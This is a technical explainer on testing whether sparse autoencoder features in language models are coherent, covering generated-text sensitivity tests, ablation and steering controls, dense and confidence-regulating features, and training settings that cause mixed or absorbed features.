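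A feature may not fire even when its pattern is present, though. Under TopK, a feature can score well on a token and still be set to zero because others scored higher. Checking its score before the cut reveals these cases. Another cause is feature absorption, which *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* illustrates with a "math" feature that doesn't fire on algebra because a narrower "algebra" feature fires instead. Someone who didn't check for this could reject a correct rule because of exceptions that the SAE's training created.

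### Writing new text to trigger the feature

If a pattern is real, the feature should fire on new text that fits it. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* defines a feature's sensitivity as the share of newly written texts on which it fires. The paper uses texts written directly from examples, because if they were written from a description of the pattern, a failure could be the fault of either the description or the feature.

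For each feature, they collected 15 examples from 2 million tokens of text. Ten were the examples that activated the feature most strongly, and the other five were sampled with a weighting towards higher activations. The language model GPT-4.1-mini was given these examples with the target tokens marked, but without a label for the feature, and wrote ten new texts with the traits the examples shared. In early trials, adding an automated label made the new texts less likely to trigger the feature, apparently because some labels were too general.

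Most features in the main experiment, on a GemmaScope SAE with a million features, scored well. But of the 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of their new texts and 23 on at most a fifth. These features had examples with a clear theme but failed to fire on many other texts on that theme.

Poor writing doesn't seem to be why some generated texts failed to trigger the feature. Human annotators compared each text with known examples of the feature, without knowing the text's source. They rated 79% of the 62 generated texts that had failed as "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of real activating texts. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs grew, from 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85–0.87 with a million.

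The test needs no label, so it suits a feature that appears incoherent. A high score would suggest that the examples share something a language model can imitate, even if nobody has put it into words. A low score is harder to interpret, since the model may have missed the pattern or there may be none. The published version excludes features that stop firing on shortened examples, which would rule out many features that depend on longer contexts. Testing those features requires longer examples and longer generated texts.

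The score also needs a baseline. A feature that fires on 1.6% of tokens, the average in Mendoza-Smith's main set-up, would fire at least once in about 28% of 20-token texts by chance if firings are independent. Running the feature on texts written for other features gives a better estimate of this background rate. The feature may also fire only because a text copies the original target tokens, so it helps to ask for some texts that avoid them.

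### Testing the code guess for feature 3045

Mendoza-Smith doesn't test the guess that feature 3045, which fires mostly on punctuation and digits, detects code-like text. A test needs passages labelled as code or prose, from documents not used to form the guess. The Pile records each document's source, which can be used for a first sorting, but forum answers often mix code with prose, so it is better to label individual passages.

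The numbers in the next table are invented to illustrate the test. They assume 100,000 tokens each of code and prose.

| Tokens | Firings in code | Firings in prose |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 4,000 of 100,000 (4%) | 200 of 100,000 (0.2%) |
| Full stops | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 50 of 5,000 (1%) |
| Digits | 800 of 4,000 (20%) | 60 of 3,000 (2%) |
| Underscores | 1,300 of 5,000 (26%) | 4 of 20 (20%) |

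In this example, the feature fires 20 times as often in code as in prose. This alone does not confirm the guess, because code contains far more underscores, and a feature that fired on a quarter of all underscores anywhere would also fire more often in code. Full stops and digits give a fairer comparison because they are common in both. Here a full stop is 30 times as likely to trigger the feature in code as in prose. If full stops and digits had both been about as likely to trigger the feature in prose as in code, the guess would have failed, whatever the top row showed. If only the full stops had differed, the feature might combine two patterns, one of them unrelated to code.

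Paulo and colleagues treat a label as a classifier that predicts where a feature fires, and the same approach works for this guess. Precision is the share of the tokens picked out by the description on which the feature really fires. Recall is the share of the feature's firings that the description picks out. The invented counts give these results for three descriptions:

| Description | Precision | Recall |
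|---|---|---|
| Any token in code | 4% | 95% |
| Full stop, digit or underscore anywhere | 16% | 74% |
| Full stop, digit or underscore in code | 25% | 71% |

Adding "in code" to the list of tokens raises precision from 16% to 25% and lowers recall by only three points, so the context clearly matters. But the feature would still not fire on three quarters of the tokens that fit the best description, so the guess would be right but incomplete. The next step would be to compare the full stops that trigger the feature with those that don't. The feature might, for example, fire on the full stop in a method call such as "list.append" but not on a decimal point.

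Recall also depends on how much code is in the sample. If code made up 5% of the text and the firing rates stayed the same, "any token in code" would cover only 51% of firings. A report should therefore give the firing rates alongside precision and recall.

There is no standard threshold for confirming such a guess, so the researcher should choose one before running the test. A reasonable threshold would require that at least 80% of firings fall in code when half the sample is code, and that full stops and digits each trigger the feature at least five times as often in code as in prose. The result should also hold across several programming languages. Firings cluster within documents, so the researcher should estimate the margin of error by resampling whole documents rather than single tokens.

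"Code-like" is broader than code, so the test should include web addresses, log files, tables and mathematical markup as near-misses. If the feature fires on these as often as on code, a label such as "structured text" would fit better. An editing test can then check the effect of context directly by placing the same full stop after a few lines of code and after a few sentences of prose.

### When to stop

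A flexible enough description can fit any set of examples. "Punctuation in code, digits in dates, or capital letters after a line break" could cover a good share of the tokens in a random sample, and adding more alternatives would cover more. In the BERT study, at least one of the two annotators saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets of random sentences. Language models may be no stricter than these annotators. The judges in Mendoza-Smith's study could answer "no clear concept", yet they labeled 84% of the features they rated from the SAE with $d$ = 7, even though that SAE's average rating was low.

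The more descriptions a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck. Suppose the researcher tests each description on ten texts, half of which trigger the feature, and accepts it if it classifies at least eight correctly. A useless description, no better than a coin toss, passes 5.5% of the time. After 20 independent useless descriptions, the chance that at least one has passed is 68%. With 100 texts and the same 80% standard, a useless description has less than a one-in-a-billion chance of passing.

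A sensible search therefore limits the number of descriptions in advance and holds back a large set of documents until the end. Each description should fit in one sentence, and an extra clause should stay only if it improves predictions on text that wasn't used to write it. Checking every new description against the held-back documents would make it more likely that one fits them by chance.

The search can stop early if a description meets the chosen standard on development text and then on the reserved documents. If the budget runs out first, the feature counts as incoherent under that search, and the record should include the window length, the range of strengths, the groupings and the number of descriptions tried.

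## Testing what the feature does to the model's output

A feature can have a simple effect on the model's predictions even when the inputs that activate it fit no describable pattern. In an SAE for Gemma 2 9B, Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model produce words related to reputation. It tends to fire where such words are likely to come next, but those contexts have little else in common. A label based on them scored only 0.6 on a test where guessing scores about 0.5. Someone who looked only at the tokens the feature fires on might well have called it incoherent.

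A researcher can look for a feature's effect on the model's output by translating its decoder direction into tokens, or by removing or amplifying the feature while the model runs.

### Translating the decoder direction into tokens

After its last layer, a language model normalises the residual stream and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, $W_U$. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. A feature's decoder direction $w_j$ has as many coordinates as the residual stream, so the same steps work on it:

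$$\ell_j = W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(w_j)$$

Here LN is the final normalisation. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest entries in $\ell_j$ and suppresses those with the lowest. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) gives the top and bottom 50 tokens to a language model, which writes a description of the feature. The projection takes a single matrix multiplication and needs no input text.

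The normalisation discards the feature's strength, so the projection ranks tokens but doesn't show how far their probabilities move. For scale, adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds by 2.7, which would raise its probability from 10% to 23%.

The projection also ignores every layer between the SAE and the output. Features 3248 and 3045 come from the fourth of Pythia-70M's six layers, so two more layers can transform their effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that descriptions based on the projection matched the model's behaviour less well in early layers than in later ones.

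Even a random direction has a top 50 tokens, and a language model asked to find a theme in them will often name one. Running the same procedure on random directions shows how often this happens. For an Expander SAE, the random directions should use only 30 coordinates each, as the SAE's own directions do.

### Removing the feature

Ablation removes a feature's contribution and lets the rest of the model run on the altered activation:

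$$h' = h - x_j w_j$$

Paulo and colleagues reach the same result in several steps. They encode the activation, record the SAE's reconstruction error, set the feature to zero, decode, and add the error back. The last step is essential because the effect of one feature would be hard to see against the effect of the reconstruction error. In Mendoza-Smith's experiments, Pythia-70M has a next-token loss of 3.44 on ordinary text and 12.73 when zeros replace the whole layer-3 activation. The Expander SAE with $d$ = 30 recovers 85% of the difference, which puts the loss with its reconstruction at about 4.82. Using the reconstruction therefore raises the loss by about 1.38 nats, which cuts the typical probability of the correct token to about a quarter of its original value.

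Averaging the loss over all tokens also dilutes the feature's effect. The median novel feature in this dictionary fires on 0.96% of tokens, so a loss increase of 0.05 nats at its target tokens raises the overall average by only about 0.0005 nats. A researcher should measure the loss at the target tokens and, separately, at the tokens after them, because attention can carry the feature's contribution forward.

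Loss alone can miss an effect, since a feature may improve some predictions and worsen others, so it helps to measure entropy and Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence too. The change in the prediction's entropy shows whether the feature makes the model more or less confident. The KL divergence, $\sum_t p(t)\ln\big(p(t)/q(t)\big)$, compares the prediction $p$ before ablation with the prediction $q$ after it, and increases whether the change is helpful or harmful.

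Subtracting any vector changes the predictions a little, so ablation needs a control. The simplest is to subtract a random vector of the same length at the same tokens. This is fairly weak because most random directions carry less of the model's activity than a feature's direction does. Another feature's decoder direction, scaled to the same length, is a stricter control.

An effect counts if it is larger than the control's or falls on tokens that a person could describe. Consistency alone isn't enough, because subtracting a fixed direction pushes the logits in much the same way each time, so even a random direction will seem to have a regular effect.

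Ablating a feature by setting its activation to zero is a natural choice when the activation is already zero on 99% of tokens. For a feature that fires on half of all tokens, zero may be unusual, and replacing the activation with its average is often safer. If ablation has no measurable effect, the feature may still carry information that the model also stores elsewhere.

### Amplifying the feature

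Amplification, or steering, adds more of the decoder direction to the activation, or holds the feature at a high value regardless of the text. Gur-Arieh and colleagues' version, TokenChange, holds the feature high on 32 random passages of 32 tokens each and averages the change in each vocabulary token's logit. Unlike the projection, this includes the effect of the later layers. A longer version has the model generate text with the feature amplified and compares it with text generated normally.

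Ablation measures what a feature contributes where it fires, while amplification also shows what it could do where it never fires. A feature might steer the model strongly at ten times its usual strength but contribute almost nothing at its normal level.

Strong amplification can also create an effect that looks meaningful. Paulo and colleagues point out that amplifying a feature strongly enough makes the model give the same predictions whatever the prompt, which is trivial to describe. They therefore compare features at equal strength, defined as the average KL divergence between the model's normal and altered predictions. For each feature, they adjust the amplification until the divergence is within about 10% of a chosen target.

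Zero-ablating the layer in Pythia-70M gives a loss of 12.73, which is worse than the 10.8 a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Missing information can't account for all of that loss. The perturbation is so large that the later layers are working on an input unlike anything in training, and they turn it into confident wrong predictions.

A sensible test starts with activations the feature reaches on real text and gradually increases the strength. A theme that appears only near the point where the output stops making sense is poor evidence of what the feature normally does.

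### What a study of dense features found

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues studied features that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers had suspected that many of these were training artefacts. Most of the analysis uses GemmaScope SAEs with about 16,000 features each, trained on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B.

Sun and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the SAE's training or from the model's activations. They trained TopK SAEs on a billion tokens at layer 25, the last layer of the model. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense features from the activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. For comparison, they trained another SAE after instead removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of features that were not dense. The first new SAE learned almost no dense features, but the comparison SAE still learned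 many. Dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features gave the same result. The number of dense features settled within about 100,000 steps, so longer training didn't remove them.

So the SAE doesn't produce dense features from just any activations. But the experiment doesn't show that the model uses the subspace, because an SAE might well assign dense features to any direction along which the activations vary a lot, whether or not later layers respond to it.

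Many of the dense features come in opposed pairs. Sun and colleagues give each feature an antipodality score:

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(w_i, w_j)$$

Here $e$ is a feature's encoder direction and $w$ its decoder direction. If two features point in exactly opposite directions, both cosines are −1 and the score is 1. Two identical features would also score 1, but a separate check found no such duplicates. Most features that fired on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9, probably because these SAEs don't allow negative activations, so a quantity that can go up or down needs one feature for each direction. Examining only one feature of the pair would show only half of that quantity's range.

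An Expander SAE with $d$ = 30 can hardly form such pairs. Two features with 30 random coordinates out of 512 share fewer than two on average, so their decoder directions cannot be close to opposite. The SAE may have to spread a two-way quantity over many features, some of which could look incoherent when examined individually. This conjecture would be easy to test by training an ordinary SAE on the same activations and looking for opposed pairs.

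Sun and colleagues sorted the dense features into six classes with automated tests.

| Class | Test for membership | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Position | activity along the feature's direction correlates with distance from the start of the text, paragraph or sentence (above 0.4 in size) | paragraph and sentence tracking mostly before layer 10, distance from the start of the text in all layers |
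| Context binding | over 75% of the changes caused by steering go in the expected direction | middle layers |
| Entropy regulation | over 20% of the encoder direction lies where $W_U$ has least effect | 40% of the dense features at layer 25 |
| Letter-specific output | at least 90 of the 100 most promoted or most suppressed tokens start with the same character | 114 features at layer 25, of which 21 are dense |
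| Part of speech | firing can be predicted from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb (AUC above 0.75) | AUC of about 0.8 for many dense features in early layers |
| Principal component | cosine above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variation | one opposed pair, with no clear meaning |

Twenty-one of the dense features at layer 25, or 20%, are letter-specific. One of them fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of its top 100 output tokens start with "r".

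Context-binding features are especially relevant to incoherent features because they seem to follow a different topic in each document. In one text, a pair of them at layer 12 separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer. In another, the same pair separated healthcare from a press conference. When a language model labelled one of these features from five examples in the same document, it gave specific labels, such as the band Greta Van Fleet. When the examples came from different documents, it gave vague labels, such as "lists or enumerations of related items or concepts".

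Examples from one document will share a topic anyway, so Sun and colleagues also tested the pairs by steering. They let Gemma continue a text normally, then with each feature of the pair amplified. A language model judged whether each continuation was closer to passages where the first feature had fired or to passages where the second had. For two of the pairs, 76.5% and 81.5% of the changes in judgment under steering were in the expected direction. Across the 11 best pairs, the judge labeled 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same document, and 53–80% when they came from other documents. Some of that gap is probably due to topic, since a continuation about casinos will resemble other passages about casinos.

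Taking only one or two examples from each document, as advised, would hide a context-binding feature. Before giving up on a feature, a researcher should therefore read all of its firings in a few long documents.

The six classes cover fewer than half of the dense features. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy mixtures of sparse features, and that some span the right subspace without aligning with the directions the model uses. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates its evidence, which supports a function for only some dense features.

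### How a feature can control confidence

Entropy regulation is a clear example of one function with many unrelated triggers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) described individual neurons that adjust a model's confidence before researchers found SAE features that do the same. In one experiment, GPT-2 Small received a sequence of 200 tokens followed by an exact copy, so it could predict the second half by copying the first. Ablating one neuron in the last layer reduced prediction entropy by up to 70%. The neuron normally makes the model less certain, which limits the penalty when a prediction is wrong.

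A feature can change the model's output without favouring any token. Some directions in the residual stream have almost no effect on the logits when multiplied by $W_U$, but a feature that writes in one of them still makes the residual stream vector longer. The final normalisation rescales this vector to a standard length, which shrinks its other components.

Suppose three tokens have logits of 4, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are 87%, 12% and 2%, and the entropy is 0.64 bits. Suppose a feature then adds a component in a direction that $W_U$ maps to zero, at right angles to the rest of the vector and 1.73 times as long. The vector becomes twice as long, so normalisation halves the logits to 2, 1 and 0. The probabilities become 67%, 24% and 9%, and the entropy rises to 1.20 bits. The ranking of the tokens stays the same.

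Ablating the feature reverses this. If the softer probabilities were accurate, removing the feature would lower the loss by 0.26 nats whenever the top token was correct, and raise it by 0.74 or 1.74 nats otherwise. The average loss would rise by only 0.16 nats, even though the entropy would fall by almost half. Someone who measured only the average loss could easily underestimate the feature's effect.

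In Gemma 2 2B, Sun and colleagues looked for features aligned with the ten directions that have the least effect on the logits. Only 0.4% of the features at layer 25 met the alignment threshold, but three quarters of those were dense. Some of the aligned features had a large effect on the entropy of the model's predictions. This effect shrank substantially when the researchers held the normalisation factor at its original value, which is good evidence that these features act through normalisation. Others had almost no effect on entropy, so alignment alone doesn't establish that a feature regulates confidence.

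These ablations removed all variation along the feature's direction at every token, which is broader than subtracting one feature when it fires. For an opposed pair, they removed both features. The results therefore measure the effect of removing the direction, and a single feature's contribution could be smaller.

A feature of this kind would look incoherent on a dashboard. It might fire on a full stop, a first name and an opening bracket, because the model is uncertain which of many tokens will follow each one. The projection doesn't help much, as it mostly turns up obscure tokens that were rare in training. A simple first check is to plot the feature's activation against the entropy of the model's predictions. If they are correlated, ablation can test whether the feature changes the entropy or only responds to it.

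### Labels based on outputs

A feature with a recognisable effect can be labelled by that effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared labels based on activating examples with labels based on the projection and on TokenChange, using thousands of features and neurons from four models. To test a label against the model's output, they generated one set of texts with the feature amplified and two sets with other features amplified. They then asked a language model to pick the set that matched the label, so a random guess had a one in three chance of being right.

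Labels based on outputs usually did better on this test, but they were usually worse than labels based on activating examples at predicting what makes the feature fire. Some gaps were as large as 15–30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests. For residual-stream features, the judge picked the right set only about 66% of the time, even with the best labels.

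Input and output labels can also complement each other. For example, one feature fires on sentences about business competition and promotes words about war. Together, the two labels suggest phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone. Gur-Arieh and colleagues read both labels for 100 SAE features and found that the two were similar for 41 features. For 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, and for another 23, the output label was a more general version of the input label. The labels for the remaining 13 had no clear connection. All of the labels in this sample had already passed both tests, so the sample doesn't show how often an output label helps when the input label has failed.

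Intervention scoring, from Paulo and colleagues, comes closer to answering that. An explainer model sees which tokens become more likely when a feature is amplified, and writes a label. A scorer model then reads text written with and without the amplification and computes how probable the label is in each case:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\ln p(\text{label}\mid\text{altered text}) - \ln p(\text{label}\mid\text{normal text})\big]$$

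If a label's probability is 1% after normal text and 4% after altered text, its score is ln 4, or about 1.4. Features from the trained SAE scored higher than those from an SAE with random weights, so the method does more than find themes in arbitrary perturbations. At layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B, features whose input labels identified target tokens poorly had slightly higher intervention scores on average. Scores were low in early layers, where features are further from the output.

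Neither paper reports what share of features without a good label can be interpreted through their effects. Paulo and colleagues say only that "many" can. Gur-Arieh and colleagues do give a count, but for dead features, which never fired on the text used to label them. They took 1,850 dead features from SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens it promotes or suppresses. Of these features, 576 (31%) fired on at least one of their prompts, and 423 of those fired on a prompt with just one ordinary token after the marker that opens a text. The method is useful for finding inputs that activate a dead feature, but an incoherent feature already has many such inputs, with no evident pattern among them.

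### What ablation would show for features 3248 and 3045

The work on dense features shows that a feature can fire on unrelated tokens and still have one function, but that doesn't mean features 3248 and 3045 do. The dense features fire on more than 10% of tokens, while the median novel feature in Mendoza-Smith's dictionary fires on about 1%. The dense-feature SAEs were also trained on far more data, and the letter-specific and entropy-regulating features appear mainly in the last layers.

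Sparser letter-specific features are a closer comparison. Sun and colleagues found 114 letter-specific features, 93 of which are not dense. Their printed examples include features for tokens starting with "br", "sl" and "cu", each of which fires on 0.6% of tokens. Almost any token can come before a word that starts with "br", so a feature like this could plausibly have targets as mixed as those of 3248.

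Mendoza-Smith's appendix doesn't report an ablation for either incoherent feature. The paper's loss measurements use 1,000 passages of 128 tokens, where a feature with the median firing rate would fire about 1,230 times. If the change in loss from ablating it had a standard deviation of 0.3 nats across firings, the average change would have a standard error of about 0.009 nats, or somewhat more because firings cluster within documents. That is precise enough to detect an average effect of a few hundredths of a nat.

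For feature 3045, the test should compare code with prose. If the feature signals to later layers that the text is code, removing it should make brackets, operators and variable names less likely, and should raise the loss more in code than in prose. The effect may be strongest several tokens after the target. Equal effects in code and prose would count against the guess, even if both were large.

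There is no such guess for feature 3248, so a broader search makes sense. A researcher could compare its activation with the entropy of the model's predictions, read the tokens it promotes most, and check whether ablating it has a similar effect after `d`, a newline and `int`. If removing it consistently made the model more confident, and did so more than the controls, "lowers confidence" would be a fair label despite the mixed targets.

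If removing either feature had no more effect than the controls, that feature would be more likely to be an artefact. Such a result would fit with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, which found that masking unstable features has only a small effect. It wouldn't prove that the feature is an artefact, because other features could compensate for its removal. About 240 features share each coordinate in this dictionary, so they could overlap considerably.

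A large effect on the output doesn't show whether the feature has one function or two. To find out, the researcher can sort the tokens the feature promotes into groups and check which group the actual next token belongs to at each firing. If brackets tend to follow some firings and surnames tend to follow the others, the feature probably combines two functions and needs a label for each.

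## Checking whether the autoencoder's training produced the feature

An SAE can combine patterns that the language model represents separately into one feature. The extent of this depends on how many features the SAE has, how many fire on each token and how much text it was trained on. To test whether one of these settings produced an incoherent feature, a researcher can change that setting, retrain the SAE and check whether the feature stays mixed, splits into separate features or disappears. Retraining with only the random seed changed shows whether the feature depended on chance.

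### Too few features

Squared error rewards mixing when an SAE has too few features. *Feature Hedging* shows this with a single-feature SAE and data containing two perpendicular directions, $f_1$ and $f_2$. Suppose the activation is $f_1$ on 30% of inputs, $f_1 + f_2$ on 10% and zero on the rest. A feature exactly along $f_1$ has an expected squared error of 0.1, because it misses $f_2$ on the 10% of inputs that contain it. Tilting the feature to include 0.3 units of $f_2$ for each unit of $f_1$ cuts the error to 0.07, so training pushes the feature toward the mixture.

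If the two concepts occur independently, the feature represents only the first. If they occur together more often than chance, it gains a positive component of the second, and if less often, a negative one. A negative component stops the feature from firing on some examples of the first concept but doesn't make it fire on new kinds of token. A positive component does, but it joins concepts that often appear together, so a reader may well recognise them as related.

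To measure this in real SAEs, the paper added 64 new features to trained SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and continued training on another 250 million tokens. Copies without the new features had the same extra training. If an old feature had been representing part of a concept that now has its own feature, its decoder direction should shift along the new features' directions, compared with the same feature in the copy. The shift was by far the largest in SAEs with 4,096 features or fewer, and it never reached zero, even with 65,536. In one case, the new feature fired on links to CSS stylesheets in web pages, and the old feature that changed most fired on "rel", an HTML attribute used in those links.

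The Expander dictionary has 4,096 features, but Pythia-70M is much smaller than Gemma 2 2B and probably represents fewer concepts, so the same threshold may not apply.

A researcher can look for signs of this kind of mixing before retraining the autoencoder. In the toy example, the mixed feature would respond to $f_2$ alone at 30% of its strength on $f_1$. Strong firings should therefore share a clear theme, and weaker firings should include other themes. If even the strongest firings look unrelated, a shortage of features is less likely to be the cause.

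The direct test is to train a larger SAE. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for GPT-2 Small with 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one and measured the reconstruction error. Some features reduced the error, so they carried information that the smaller SAE had missed. Others duplicated information the smaller SAE already had, and these increased the error unless the researchers removed their counterparts from the smaller SAE.

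Larger SAEs don't always have simpler features, though. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with only six features, but then two must fire for each coloured shape. A larger SAE can learn a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", and use one at a time. Leask and colleagues found real examples by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person".

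An incoherent feature that mixes several patterns fires where any one of them is present, unlike a "blue square" feature, which fires only on things that are both blue and square and is therefore narrower than a feature for either property. If a larger SAE has a separate, nameable feature for each group of tokens the original feature fires on, the original SAE's small dictionary probably caused the mixing.

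### The wrong number of active features

L0 is the average number of features that fire on each token. In a TopK SAE, it equals $k$. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, generated synthetic activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained SAEs with an L0 of 5, 11 or 18. The SAE with the correct L0, 11, recovered all the features. At 18, some of the SAE's features were mixtures of the known ones but many were still correct, while at 5 every feature was a mixture.

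When an SAE can use only five of the eleven features, each active feature can reduce the error by also representing part of the features that usually occur with it. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE that had the true features under the same limit. In a smaller test with a true L0 of 2, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso started training from the correct solution with an L0 of 1.8, and the features still became mixtures. A low reconstruction error is therefore not evidence that features are clean.

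They propose a different check, the average overlap between decoder directions:

$$c_{\mathrm{dec}} = \frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\left|\cos(w_i, w_j)\right|$$

Mixed features tend to share components, so they overlap more, which raises $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$. In the synthetic data, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs with 32,768 features for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The features were also most useful as inputs to simple classifiers at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. For Gemma, $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is nearly flat over a wide range of higher L0 values, so it is better for ruling out an L0 that is too low than for finding the best one.

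The right value for Pythia-70M is unknown, and 200 may be far too high for such a small model. Comparing $c_{\mathrm{dec}}$ at several values of $k$ would help, as long as every run has the same $d$. Most pairs of Expander features share only a few coordinates, which keeps the average cosine low whatever $k$ is.

If $k$ seems too low, retraining from scratch is safer than raising $k$ in an existing SAE. In the synthetic data, an SAE whose L0 rose gradually from 2 to 11 kept many of its wrong features, while one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the correct ones. A single value of $k$ also may not suit every feature. At an L0 of 750, some features in the Gemma SAE seemed to become cleaner while others became more mixed.

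### Weak matches that fill the quota

TopK keeps 64 features active even on simple tokens, so some of a feature's targets may be arbitrary. A researcher can check for this without retraining by recording where the feature's activation ranks among the 64 each time it fires. If the firings in the top 20 share a theme and the unrelated targets mostly rank 50th or lower, the fixed number of active features is a likely cause. The entropy of the high-ranked firings should then be clearly lower than that of an equal number of firings chosen at random.

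There should also be fewer weak firings with a method that doesn't require exactly 64 features per token. BatchTopK shares the quota across a batch, so complex tokens can have more active features than simple ones. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that this is why JumpReLU SAEs worked much better than BatchTopK ones when L0 was high. If the feature's top-ranked firings are just as diffuse, the quota can't be the whole explanation.

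### Exceptions taken over by narrower features

Absorption makes a feature look arbitrary by stopping it from firing on some of its clearest cases. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a Gemma 2 2B feature that fires on most tokens starting with "s" but not on "short". A narrower feature for the word "short" fires instead, and its decoder direction also carries some of the "starts with s" information. The SAE becomes sparser without losing accuracy because one feature fires where two otherwise would.

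The narrow feature's direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the "starts with s" direction, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the narrow feature fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount along that direction. Ablating it sharply reduced the model's preference for the correct first letter. This effect mostly disappeared when the researchers first removed the "starts with s" component from the narrow feature.

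Absorption leaves the broad feature firing only on tokens that the narrower features don't cover. It doesn't combine unrelated patterns in that feature. If a "starts with s" feature stopped firing on all common words, the remaining fragments and rare names might look random, especially on a dashboard that doesn't show where the feature fails to fire. To test for absorption, a researcher can collect tokens that fit a proposed rule but don't trigger the feature, then check whether a few narrow features account for them.

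Increasing the dictionary size would make absorption worse. Chanin and colleagues found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs, and some in every SAE they tested. Their metric counts only cases where the main features don't fire at all and one other feature clearly dominates, so it probably underestimates the total. A smaller dictionary or a larger $k$ should make the broad feature fire on some of the cases it now misses.

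### Too little text and too few coordinates

The Expander SAE was trained on only 200,000 tokens of text, so a pattern that appears once in every 10,000 tokens would have appeared about 20 times. Repeating those tokens over 5,000 training steps gives the SAE more chances to fit the same examples, but adds no new examples to show which of their shared details are accidental.

The average feature would fire 3,125 times in one pass through that text. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* used a billion tokens and 16,384 features in its main experiment, where the corresponding number is about 3.9 million. If a feature reflects accidents of the training text, it should fire more strongly or on a narrower set of tokens in that text than in new text. An easy first check is to compare equal numbers of firings from the training text and from new text.

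The limit of 30 coordinates per feature could also produce mixtures. If a concept's direction is spread evenly over all 512 coordinates, a feature that uses only 30 of them can have a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{30/512}$, or about 0.24, with that direction. Covering every coordinate would take at least 18 features. Concepts concentrated in a few coordinates are easier to represent, but only if some feature includes those coordinates.

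The encoder has the same limit because Mendoza-Smith reuses the decoder weights for it. A feature gives the same score to any two activations that agree on its 30 coordinates, however much they differ on the other 482, which could easily produce unrelated targets. A good comparison would be the version Mendoza-Smith trained that also shares weights between the encoder and decoder but has no limit on coordinates. If diffuse features were much less common in that version, the architecture would explain them better than anything in Pythia-70M.

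### What changes when the settings change

The table gives the expected effect of changing one setting at a time. The effects of dictionary size and $k$ on hedging and absorption come from experiments, while many of the other entries are inferences from how each mechanism works.

| Possible cause | Larger dictionary | Larger k | More training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few features | mixture splits | little change | mixture stays |
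| k too low | mixture may stay | mixture weakens | mixture stays |
| k too high | uncertain | mixture worsens | mixture stays |
| Quota filled with weak matches | little change | more weak firings | little change |
| Absorption | more exceptions | fewer exceptions | exceptions stay or increase |
| Too little text | fewer examples per feature | uncertain | mixture splits or disappears |

Two causes can act at once, and fixing one can make the other worse. A larger dictionary reduces hedging but increases absorption, so a feature might stop firing on unrelated tokens but also fail to fire on some tokens that fit its label. Each comparison also needs several random seeds, because a feature can disappear from a larger SAE by chance.

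### Three concepts in one feature

Researchers usually compare features from different runs by the cosine similarity between their decoder directions. A common threshold is 0.7, which Leask and colleagues chose for GPT-2 after exploratory analysis. Features from a larger SAE tended to add information to a smaller one if their highest cosine similarity with any of the smaller SAE's features was below 0.7. Leask and colleagues used 0.4 for GemmaScope, so 0.7 isn't a general standard.

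A mixture can fail this test even when another SAE contains all its parts. Suppose a model represents three concepts along (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1). One SAE learns all three, while another learns the mixture

$$w = \frac{(1,1,1)}{\sqrt{3}}$$

The cosine between $w$ and each of the three true directions is $1/\sqrt{3}$, or 0.58, so $w$ has no match at the 0.7 threshold. But $w$ lies entirely within the space spanned by the three directions, and each accounts for a third of its squared length. An equal mixture of two directions has a cosine of 0.71 with each, so it would match both. A feature can therefore pass the test and still represent more than one concept.

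Suppose a mixture combines three equally common concepts, each of which fires on four equally likely tokens and so has an entropy of 2 bits. If the concepts share no tokens, the mixture fires equally often on twelve tokens, and its entropy is $\log_2 12$, or 3.58 bits. Of that, 1.58 bits come from which concept is present and 2 bits from which of its tokens appears.

Feature 3248 has about 98 effective tokens. If it combined concepts of four tokens each, it would need about 25 of them, and its cosine with each would be only 0.2. Three concepts of about 33 tokens each would also be enough, which seems more plausible. A search for hidden concepts should therefore look for a few broad ones before trying to find dozens of narrow ones.

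### How often features reappear

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how much individual features depend on the random seed. The main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on the residual stream at layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and $k = 64$. All were trained on the same data in the same order and differed only in their starting weights.

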